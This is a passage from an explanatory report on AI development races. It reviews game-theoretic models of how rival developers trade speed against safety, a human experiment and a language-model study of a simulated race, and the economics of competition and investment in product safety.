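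The balance between these effects depends on decisiveness (m). As m falls, level rivals regain some caution, and rivals who know they are far apart soon return to full precautions. Sides that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because they can never rule out that the other is close. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the crossover in the 2022 draft is at a decisiveness of about 6, where a performance lead of 0.25 wins about 82% of the time. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge above that point, as Armstrong and colleagues found, and safer below it. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as either, but Emery-Xu and colleagues regard it as unrealistic, because anyone building a technology has some idea of how it is going.

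Frontier AI developers publish benchmark scores, and the top eight have similar scores. In this model, public knowledge that developers are so close is dangerous if the race is decisive.

Uncertainty can also make a wide lead feel narrow. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was unlikely, but some of them stayed worried until the first test in 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute part of the decision to continue to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. However, the 2022 draft cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former US nuclear planner, for the point that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become clear.

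In the model so far, only the winner's system can cause harm. That fits AI companies badly, because a company in third place still has customers running its models. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also let overall safety be a weighted average of both sides' care. With µ = 1.44, e = 0.9, a fully decisive race and no information, each side chooses a safety level of 0.8 if only the winner's care counts. If both sides' care counts equally, each chooses 0.44, and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 56%. Safety falls because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and can rely on the other's. The risk rises further when capabilities differ, since the loser is usually the side that took less care.

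### When a laggard gambles and when it gives up

In that model the two sides choose once, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) the race unfolds over time, so a laggard can wait, catch up or gamble. Each side has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy a version of the technology or hold off. The strongest version its knowledge allows is the most likely to win and the most likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 a side has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1.

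Suppose, as a simplified example, that a laggard has one last chance to deploy before its rival wins next month. Deploying gives it a 35% chance of winning, a 15% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of achieving nothing, in which case the rival wins. If the laggard's loss is 1 from a disaster and e from the rival winning, holding back means a loss of e. Deploying means an average loss of 0.15 + 0.5e, which is smaller than e if e is above 0.3. If the laggard's technology is worse and wins only 10% of the time, with the same risk of disaster, the average loss from deploying is 0.15 + 0.75e, and the laggard holds back unless e is above 0.6.

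Stafford and colleagues find the same two influences in the full model. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners while it is behind, and the leader may take more risk in response. The danger then falls if the laggard draws level. They compare this to a running race, in which runners who are neck and neck don't cheat if they might be caught and runners far behind accept defeat, but a runner slightly behind may see cheating as the only way to win.

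Whether a narrower lead makes developers less careful depends partly on how large the gap was to begin with. Cutting a hopeless gap to a small one can lead a company that had given up to take more risks, and closing the gap completely can make it more careful again. The eighth-ranked frontier developer is about seven months behind the leader, which is probably close enough to tempt it to take risks. How much it would be hurt by coming second is harder to judge. A division of a large, profitable company can survive that, while a start-up that needs its next funding round may not.

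A safer technology can also bring a laggard back into the race. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, e is 0.3 and one side is ahead. When the most powerful available version carries a disaster risk of about 17% to 20% per deployment, the laggard waits, and both sides deploy their strongest versions only once they are level. Below about 17%, both deploy their strongest versions at every stage. A safety improvement that lowered the risk from 18% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. In Gan's model, racing harder cancels at most about a third of the benefit of better safety research, but here it can outweigh the benefit. They find that further improvements always help once the technology is safe enough, and that this point comes sooner when enmity is high.

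### An experiment with people

Few researchers have tested any of this on people. The Anh Han and co-authors have published evolutionary models of AI races since 2020. In these models, each company follows a simple rule instead of calculating an equilibrium, and companies copy the rules that earn more. In the 2020 model, the advantage of being first can make unsafe development attractive to each company even though it raises the chance of harm. Later versions added rewards, penalties and companies of unequal strength.

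*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people in an online game about a race between two AI companies. Each person played a company against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe rival. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

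Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90%. The three groups differed only in this maximum. The expected pay below is for pairs who always make the same choice.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices, average per player | Expected pay if both always play Safe | Expected pay if both always play Unsafe |
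|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | £1.18 | £1.22 |
| 60% | 56% | £1.18 | £0.54 |
| 90% | 56% | £1.18 | £0.14 |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but people played it almost equally often at both. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk also did not predict how they played.

The 10% group chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation and barely reached statistical significance. (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly reverses the direction.) Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant once they controlled for nationality and other traits.

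Because the registered predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe right after their opponent had. In one analysis, this more than doubled the odds, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. In the registered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimated effect was much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

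The finding in the title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of that player choosing Unsafe by about a third. This was significant only when the analysis also accounted for the player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that averaged over these situations found no clear effect of position. The data are consistent with Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a capable laggard gambles, but they do not establish that falling behind causes recklessness.

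Players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so their position in the game also depends on their earlier choices. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their estimates are associations. An experiment that gave some players a random head start would avoid this problem. The gaps between players were also small, because one round can change the distance by only half a step, so the game provides little evidence about when a player who is behind gives up.

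The study's evolutionary model predicts a much sharper response to risk than people showed. When companies strongly favor copying successful rules, Unsafe play falls from 98% at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at 90%. The model comes closer to what people did only when success has little influence on which rules spread and companies switch rules at random more often. Part of the prediction arises because only winners can suffer a setback in the game, so a player facing a 90% risk does well to stay half a step behind a reckless rival and keep its earnings.

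### Language models and more than two companies

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Han and Fernández Domingos, had language models play the same game a few weeks later (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Over the first five rounds of the two-player version, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and three Google Gemini models between 73% and 83%. People's play varied a great deal, while most of the models played within a narrow range.

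The study also included races with three, four and five companies, using two small OpenAI models. In theory, the temptation to play Unsafe grows with the number of companies. If everyone plays Safe, two companies tie for 50 units each and five tie for 20 each. A company that gets ahead by playing Unsafe once therefore gains 50 units in the two-company race and 80 in the five-company race, before accounting for the risk of a setback. Careful companies also earn less per round in larger races. When all play Safe, each company earns 1 unit per round in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five.

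The models' rates of unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano's rates were 84%, 87% and 84%. Each figure comes from 30 races, and there was no matching two-company group. Changing the number of companies also changed the payments and the length of the instructions, so Pham and colleagues do not treat the results as an effect of group size.

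Position affected only one of the two models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last, while GPT-5.4-nano was reckless in every position. When the instructions described the company's head as a risk-taker, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reflects the same problem as in the human data, where reckless players become leaders.

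Wording had a far larger effect than position. Across the models tested this way, changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well such players understand the game. A different small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. These results are weak evidence about how companies behave, but they may be more useful for predicting what happens when a company lets an AI agent make such decisions.

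### From a £2 prize to a company

The obvious objection to the human experiment is that its stakes were small. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 14p each instead of £1.18, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Some may not have worked out the odds, and others may have enjoyed the gamble. A company with billions of dollars at stake would employ people to work out the odds.

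Even with a bigger prize, the experiment could not separate the pressure of a race from the appeal of a higher payment. The unsafe choice paid more in every round whether or not a player cared about winning, and nobody played without a rival. The experiment also leaves out the hazard externality, because a reckless winner lost only their own earnings. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt someone else, or less careful if others bore the losses instead.

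Other evidence makes the behaviour of laggards more believable. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took more risk when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took most of the prize, though the effect varied with the rules and the participants. Copying an opponent's last move is also common in repeated games of cooperation. It is reasonable to expect company executives to do some of both, but the experiment doesn't show how much. The developers' own records of testing and release are better evidence of that.

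Copying also depends on what rivals can see. After every round, each participant saw whether the other had chosen Safe or Unsafe. An AI company can see when a rival releases a model and how the model scores, but not how much testing the rival skipped. A company could therefore mistake a fast but careful rival for a reckless one and cut its own testing in response.

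## Can rivals who share a danger slow down without an agreement?

Companies that copy their rivals can copy caution as well as recklessness. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why coordination is hard when each firm would slow down if the others did.

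In most race models, developers choose their speed or safety level once. A developer that can change its choice at any time can respond to what its rivals have done. Slowing down can therefore benefit a developer if it leads a rival to slow down too.

### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment. The paper appeared in September, the same month Amodei called for developers to pace the frontier, meaning to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can catch up.

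Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and a year at full speed adds one unit to its capability. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, and only then, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Even during a pause, a system above the threshold stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

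A firm's profit rises at a rate α as its own capability grows and falls at a smaller rate β as its rival's grows. If both firms develop at full speed, each one's profit grows by α − β a year.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance together at speed g. A firm that falls behind races until it catches up, and the leader chooses when to wait for it.

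Suppose that the hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, is a constant λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. Starting level at the threshold, each firm's future profits, as a multiple of its current annual profit, are worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) if both race

1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace

Pacing pays both firms at least as much as racing when the hazard λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth they give up by slowing down. If α − β is 10% a year and g is one half, that threshold is 5% a year. The table uses these values, with α = 30%, β = 20% and a discount rate of 15%.

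| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Strategies that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | Racing |
| 5% | 10 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | Pacing |

Below 5%, no promise to pace can last. A firm that races will get at least the racing payoff, because its rival can't go faster than it does.

The danger has to be large before pacing becomes possible. A hazard of 4% a year adds up to a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years, yet both firms in the example would still race. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted society's losses. Faster profit growth also makes pacing harder. If joint progress raised profits by 40% a year instead of 10%, the hazard would have to reach 20% a year for pacing to be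 possible.

### Why racing survives

At a hazard of 10%, both firms in the table would rather both pace than both race, yet both racing is still an equilibrium. Suppose firm A expects firm B to race whatever happens. If they are level and A slows down, B takes the lead. The danger depends only on the more capable firm, so A loses profit without reducing the danger.

If A is ahead, it can reduce the danger for a while by keeping to the threshold until B catches up. This costs A (1 − g)α, or 15% a year in profit growth, to avoid a hazard of 10%, so A keeps racing. If B slowed down too, its progress would hurt A less, and A would get back (1 − g)β, or 10% a year, leaving a net cost of only 5%. Above a hazard of 15%, a leader would hold back even without its rival's cooperation, and racing at all times would no longer be an equilibrium.

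The range in which both outcomes are possible is therefore (1 − g)β wide. The more a rival's progress hurts a firm, the wider the range in which two firms could pace safely but may race instead.

The pacing equilibrium needs no contract, because each firm knows that if it speeds up, the other will race too. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for a broad class of profit functions, the threat to race forever if either firm stops pacing can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing gives both firms at least as high a payoff as racing. This holds as long as the hazard stays low enough for the threat to be credible.

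Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar pattern for two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. Both race if they think the harm from losing control would be small compared with the benefit of winning, and both pause if they think it would be large. At levels of harm in between, each state can be willing to pause only if it expects the other to, or the leader can pause while a laggard that sees a chance to overtake keeps racing, much like the gambling laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model.

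Even firms that follow the pacing strategy keep racing if they start too far above the threshold. In the example with a 10% hazard, the limit is about 1.6 years of full-speed development above it. Beyond that, safety would need more than three years to catch up, and the firms would lose more by waiting than by taking the risk.

Faster safety progress makes it easier for rivals to slow down. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, pacing would become possible at a hazard of 1%, and racing would stop being an equilibrium above 3%. But if the hazard instead grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

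Cooperation between the firms doesn't always lead to safety. If r + λ is below α, as in the example at 10%, the firms can earn more by taking turns pushing into dangerous territory than by pacing.

### How soon a rival notices

The threat to respond works only if a firm can see what its rival is doing. Developers use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a capability and deploying it. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the delay and, once its rival finds out, keep the lead it has built.

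In the example, pacing can survive any delay at a hazard of 15% or more, because racing isn't worth the danger even against a rival that never responds. Between 5% and 15%, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, with a limit of nearly six years at a hazard of 10% and one year at 6%. Fiercer rivalry shortens these limits. With α at 100% and β at 90%, joint progress is worth the same as before but a lead is worth far more, and the limits fall to just under a year and about two and a half months, respectively. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most where the hazard is only just high enough to support it, or where small leads bring large profits.

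Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay. Such openness makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams act only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond when it learns of a rival's burst of speed, which makes the burst less attractive.

Both firms also need to agree on where the safety threshold is. The model assumes they do, but real developers disagree about how much safety research has achieved. A more pessimistic rival can think a firm is racing when that firm thinks it is pacing.

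In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can't resume development once they stop. The danger comes from building more capable systems, so a firm that stops can safely keep selling what it has. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of capability. Past that level, further progress isn't worth the danger even to a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

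Firms develop AI further before stopping when competition is stronger. In one example, firms that split the market evenly regardless of their capabilities stop after about 1 unit of development. If a one-unit lead instead wins a firm 73% of the market, they may go as far as 3.5 units.

When firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. Better monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm then does better by waiting for proof that the other has stopped than by stopping at once.

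### Releasing too early or too late

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release a product, rather than how fast they develop it. Two firms each have an AI system that may be unsafe. A firm can release it now, or test it for one period and then decide. Testing may miss a problem, but release shows for certain whether the system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one after one period of damage. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market if its rival joins later.

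The advantage of being first can make both firms release too early. Suppose a firm with the whole market earns 100 per period from a safe system and pays 100 in liability for an unsafe one. Each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and testing is perfect. A firm that releases early then loses 10 on average and learns nothing that a test would not have shown. The two firms together would earn most by waiting.

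But if the first mover keeps 80% of the market, being first is worth an extra 30 in the second period whenever both systems are safe. If the systems' risks are unrelated, both are safe 20% of the time, so being first is worth about 6. If the systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, both are safe 45% of the time, so being first is worth 13.5. Because 13.5 is more than the loss of 10, each firm then releases early whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

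Unrelated risks don't guarantee that firms will wait either. If both release early, they split the market and the loss, so each loses only 5. The gain of 6 outweighs that loss, but not the loss of 10 from releasing alone. Each firm therefore does what it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute joint early release to fear of missing out.

When rivals' systems are similar, firms can also wait too long, because each can learn whether its own system is safe by watching the other release first. Suppose there is a 60% chance that both systems are unsafe and a 40% chance that both are safe. A test catches an unsafe system 75% of the time, and the first firm to release keeps only 55% of the market. The table shows each firm's expected profit.

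| | B releases now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases now** | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 18 |
| **A waits** | A 18, B 2 | A 7, B 7 |

A and B each do better by waiting, whatever the other does. So both wait and expect 7 each, although they would expect 10 each if both released. Each would prefer that the other run the experiment of releasing and bear the damage.

Whether firms release too early or too late depends largely on the risk that a system is unsafe and on the first mover's advantage. In Choi and colleagues' main case, firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late as that risk rises. When it exceeds about 73%, no firm releases early, which also maximises their joint profit. When it is below two-thirds, a larger first-mover advantage can make firms release too early when they would otherwise have waited too long.

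"Too late" means later than is best for the firms' combined profits. Choi and colleagues find that society is better off when both firms wait, provided that an unsafe system would do great damage to outsiders and the two periods count about equally. In that case, a firm that holds back to learn from its rival's mistakes may protect the public without intending to.

The model fits some AI risks better than others. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot from its own servers but can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If a disaster ended both firms, neither would have a second period in which to use the lesson.

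### When the catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the December 2025 model with the "suicide region", gives the opposite answer to Fudenberg and Koh's, because even a very large shared catastrophe doesn't deter its players. Two players compete to deploy AGI, and the first deployment ends the game. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, I the cost of deploying it, p the chance that it is safe and C the loss to each player in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

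pV − (1 − p)C − I for deploying first

−(1 − p)C for letting the rival deploy

The expected catastrophe, (1 − p)C, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. The player deploys if pV is greater than I. If p is one half and I is 10, the player deploys at any V above 20, regardless of C. But if C is 1,000, deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 1,020. The suicide region, which here runs from 20 to 1,020, grows as C rises.

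The result depends on the assumption in the second line that if a player waits, its rival always deploys an equally risky system at once. Waiting therefore changes who creates the danger but doesn't prevent it. The model allows safety to improve over time, but it compares the two payoffs at a single date, so it leaves out the benefit of the safety research that the players could do if both waited.

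A small change to this assumption restores deterrence. Suppose that when one player waits, there is a 10% chance that the other waits too and nothing happens. If C is 1,000, the expected loss from waiting falls from 500 to 450, and a player deploys only if V is above 120. If C is a million, V must be above 100,020.

The 2025 paper justifies its assumption by describing a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. It contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and can cooperate if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Fudenberg and Koh's racing equilibrium has the same logic as the 2025 model, since a firm that is level with a rival committed to racing would not reduce the danger by slowing down. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether one developer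 slowing down would change what the others do.

The risk of catastrophe can even speed up the race when each player believes its own system is safer. Suppose a player gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 45%. If the loss from catastrophe, C, is 1,000, deploying first appears to reduce the expected loss by 50, which exceeds the cost of 10. The player would deploy even if AGI had no other value to it, and a larger C would strengthen the motive. This can't happen in Fudenberg and Koh's models, because the danger depends on how advanced the leading system is, not on who built it.

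### Third firms and safety budgets

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and Choi and colleagues both model only two firms, but Epoch AI's scores put the eight leading developers within about seven months of one another. If two leaders slowed down and a third firm kept racing, the third firm would eventually determine the level of danger.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh argue that their result for firms that can see each other stop extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it and stop in turn, until the last firm has no reason to go on. This reasoning depends on every firm following. If a developer were 95% sure that each of seven rivals would follow its lead, independently of the others, it could be only about 70% sure that all seven would.

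We can also learn little from these models about how much firms spend on safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so they can invest in safety only by taking more time. Choi and colleagues assume that testing is free and its accuracy is fixed, and they leave firms' own investment in safety to future research. Gan's race model also holds the share of computing power for safety constant.

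If the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could pay for faster safety progress (a higher g), pacing would become possible at a lower hazard. But both firms would benefit whichever one paid, so each would prefer that the other did. The model also has no customers who would choose the safer of two products, so neither firm can gain an advantage over the other by spending more on safety.

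## Can competitive pressure make firms invest more in safety?

If some customers prefer safer products, a firm can take business from its rivals by being safer. Competitive pressure, which shortens testing in race models, could then lead firms to test for longer. Two branches of economics bear on whether this happens, one on whether competition makes firms innovate more and the other on what quality of product firms choose to sell.

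### Schumpeter, Arrow and the inverted U

Economists use "Schumpeterian" for two nearly opposite claims, both from Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1950, first published in 1942). The first is that the competition that matters comes from new products and methods, which wipe out established businesses instead of trimming their profit margins. Schumpeter called this creative destruction. The second is that large firms with some market power do much of the innovating, because temporary protection from competition lets them recover what they spend. Edward Mason criticised Schumpeter's attitude to antitrust law in a 1951 essay that appears in McCraw's *Joseph Schumpeter on Competition* (2008).

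Kenneth Arrow disputed the claim about market power in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which compares a monopolist with an inventor who licenses an idea to a competitive industry. Suppose a product costs 60 per unit to make, an invention would cut that to 50, and buyers purchase 100 − p units at a price of p. A monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and earns 400. After the invention it charges 75, sells 25 and earns 625, so the invention is worth 225 to it. In a competitive industry the price is 60 and buyers take 40 units. The inventor can charge producers a royalty of 10 per unit without raising the price, and collects 400.

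The monopolist gains less partly because it sells fewer units on which to save, and partly because the invention replaces profits it already earns. A bigger invention shows the second effect more clearly. If the cost fell to 10, both the monopolist and the outside inventor would earn 2,025, but the monopolist would gain only 1,625 because it was already earning 400.

In Arrow's competitive industry, one inventor has the idea to itself and can charge everyone else for using it, so the firms are not in a race between equals. He saw one possible argument for monopoly, that a monopolist may be better at keeping the benefits of an invention from leaking to others. He also counted a temporary monopoly that newcomers can challenge as closer to competition, and a developer whose model stays in first place for seven weeks has that kind of monopoly.

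His result applies to inventions that cut costs, whereas a safer AI model is a better product. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a later paper, finds that the ranking can reverse for new products. In one of its models, a monopolist that would sell both the old and the new product has a stronger incentive to innovate than a firm whose rival sells the old one, but only if the new product is of higher quality.

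Later economists found evidence on both sides, and Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, tried to reconcile it. In their model, competition encourages firms that are level with each other to innovate and discourages firms that are behind. Suppose each industry has two firms. When one is a step ahead, it earns 10 and the laggard earns 0. When they are level, each earns an amount that shrinks as competition gets fiercer. If that amount falls from 4 to 0, a level firm's gain from pulling ahead rises from 6 to 10, which is called the escape-competition effect. The laggard's gain from catching up falls from 4 to 0.

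The table simplifies the model by assuming that firms consider only immediate gains. Each unit of gain adds two percentage points to a firm's yearly chance of innovating, and laggards get an extra ten points because copying is easier than discovering. Leaders do not innovate.

| Profit of each firm when level | Level firm's yearly chance of innovating | Laggard's yearly chance | Share of industries that are level | Innovations per 100 industries per year |
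|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (weak competition) | 10% | 20% | 50% | 20.0 |
| 4 | 12% | 18% | 43% | 20.6 |
| 2 | 16% | 14% | 30% | 19.5 |
| 0 (fierce competition) | 20% | 10% | 20% | 16.0 |

Innovation first rises with competition, because evenly matched firms try harder. But the harder they try, the sooner one pulls ahead, so more industries end up with a leader and a discouraged laggard, and total innovation falls. A graph of innovation against competition therefore looks like an upside-down U.

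Aghion and colleagues tested this using US patents taken out by British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were. Because successful innovation also raises margins, the researchers used policy changes, such as privatisations, to isolate the effect of competition. They found the inverted U, and it was steeper in industries where firms were closer together in technology.

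Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the shape. Aamir Hashmi (2013) ran a similar analysis on American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation, which he attributed to firms in American industries being less evenly matched than firms in British ones. Juan Correa (2012) reanalyzed the British data and found that competition went with more innovation until the early 1980s and had no clear effect afterwards.

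### Innovation in what?

These theories predict how much firms innovate, but not what kind of innovation they choose. In Aghion and colleagues' model, a step ahead is anything that raises profit. If buyers pay for capability, the escape-competition effect makes evenly matched rivals spend more on capability. The race models predict the same thing, and the contest term in Gan's model has much the same effect. The two literatures make different predictions only if a firm can also get ahead of its rivals by being safer.

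Competition can make firms invest more in safety only if customers can tell which product is safer and would themselves be worse off choosing the less safe one. The safer firm must also keep its advantage long enough to profit from it. Safety also competes with other uses of the same money. If $10 million of safety work would win 3% of the market and $10 million of capability work would win 8%, stronger competition moves money towards capability, even though customers care about safety.

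Some work meets all these conditions because it improves both safety and usefulness. A coding assistant that stops deleting users' files is safer and easier to sell. Research on whether a model is concealing its aims is harder to justify commercially, at least while such concealment has not harmed customers.

Research also spreads, and this was Arrow's larger worry. He argued that private firms invest too little in research under either market structure, and least of all in basic research, whose results feed into other research. Such work is likely to pay the firm that does it only if others cannot use the results. For safety research, this creates a conflict between private and public benefit. A reliable test for deception would do the most good if every developer used it, but then it would give no developer an advantage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists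 these spillovers, along with high upfront costs, among the reasons that frontier developers may underinvest in safety research. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and argues that insurers could correct some of these problems.)

### Customers who pay for safety

Suppose two firms sell AI coding assistants to 1,000 businesses at the same fixed price, and each customer is worth $100 a year to its supplier. A lightly tested assistant damages files, which costs each customer an average of $30 a year. Thorough testing prevents the damage and costs a firm $10,000 a year. For every $10 more that one assistant is worth to customers than the other, 50 customers switch to it. The table shows each firm's yearly profit.

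| | B tests thoroughly | B does little testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests thoroughly** | A $40,000, B $40,000 | A $55,000, B $35,000 |
| **A does little testing** | A $35,000, B $55,000 | A $50,000, B $50,000 |

Each firm earns $5,000 more by testing, whatever the other does, so both test. Each ends up with $10,000 less than if neither had tested, while their customers avoid $30,000 of damage. As in the race example, competition leaves both firms worse off, but here it increases safety, and the added safety is worth more than it costs.

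Testing is profitable only if customers notice at least $20 of the $30 difference. If they notice half of it, the safer firm attracts 75 customers worth $7,500 in total, which does not cover the cost, and both firms stop testing. If the harm falls on outsiders, no customer switches and neither firm tests. A safeguard can also lose a firm customers if some of them prefer an assistant that never refuses a request.

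Companies don't always fix the safety problems they know about. Brundage, one of Askell's co-authors in 2019, notes in *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration* that AI companies routinely disclose known flaws, such as false answers about health and some help with making dangerous weapons. He thinks their standard practice is to leave much of this unfixed, with the implied excuse that competition leaves no time. He adds that the market might deal with such risks if companies had to bear the costs they impose on the world, which he says they currently don't.

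More rivals can also weaken the incentive to invest in safety, even when customers are fully informed. Suppose the number of customers a firm gains by being safer is proportional to its market share times its rivals' combined share, a common assumption in models of demand. The gain from testing is then $15,000 with two firms, $9,600 with five and $5,400 with ten. Testing still costs $10,000, so no firm tests when there are five or more.

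The result is different for a precaution that has a cost for each customer, such as monitoring accounts for misuse. At $20 per customer, its benefit to the firm exceeds its cost by about 15% with two firms and 75% with ten, because a small firm has fewer customers to monitor and more to win. Testing a model before release costs roughly the same no matter how many people use it. Competition among many firms could therefore improve monitoring and reduce testing at the same time.

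### One seller or several

The firms in the example cannot change their prices. A single seller that could raise its price might also test, since its 1,000 customers would together pay up to $30,000 a year to avoid the damage.

Michael Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) showed why this reasoning can fail. A seller that charges everyone the same price can raise it only by as much as its least committed customers will accept. Suppose 600 of the businesses have little to lose and would pay $5 each for better testing, while the other 400 would pay $67.50 each, so the total is still $30,000. If the 600 are already close to giving up the product, the monopolist can add only $5 to the price without losing them. Testing would then bring in only $5,000 more, so the monopolist does not test.

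Spence's argument also implies that a monopolist can provide more quality than the average customer wants to pay for, if the customers closest to leaving are the most cautious ones. This case may fit AI better, because the customers a developer is trying to win could be hospitals and banks that hesitate to adopt a model. Eytan Sheshinski (1976) also found that a monopolist's quality can be too high or too low. Neither result shows whether competition would do better or worse than a monopolist, since that depends on which customers the rivals are competing for.

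Buyers who cannot inspect a product may still learn about its safety from its price. *Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1995) models a firm that knows how safe its product is and customers who do not. When customers would bear most of the loss from an accident, a high price signals a safe product. When the firm would bear most of it, a low price signals a safe product, because a firm with a safe product expects to pay less compensation on each sale.

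Trout argues that the market reinforces liability law well for product accidents and small risks, but disciplines firms too little when a catastrophe would hurt people who never bought the product. Liability law is also limited in those cases. A firm with $10 billion in assets has the same reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster as a $1 trillion one, because it can't pay more than it has.

Reputation can give firms a reason to invest in safety even when customers learn about safety only after buying. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a firm keeps its quality up only if the future profit it would lose by cutting quality outweighs the savings. In the coding example, a firm that skips testing saves $10,000 this year. If its customers would find out and leave for good next year, and the firm discounts the future at 25% a year, it is better off testing as long as it earns at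 least $2,500 a year by doing so. At $100 per customer, it earns $40,000 a year. If a price war cuts the price to $22, it earns only $1,000, and skipping the tests becomes more profitable.

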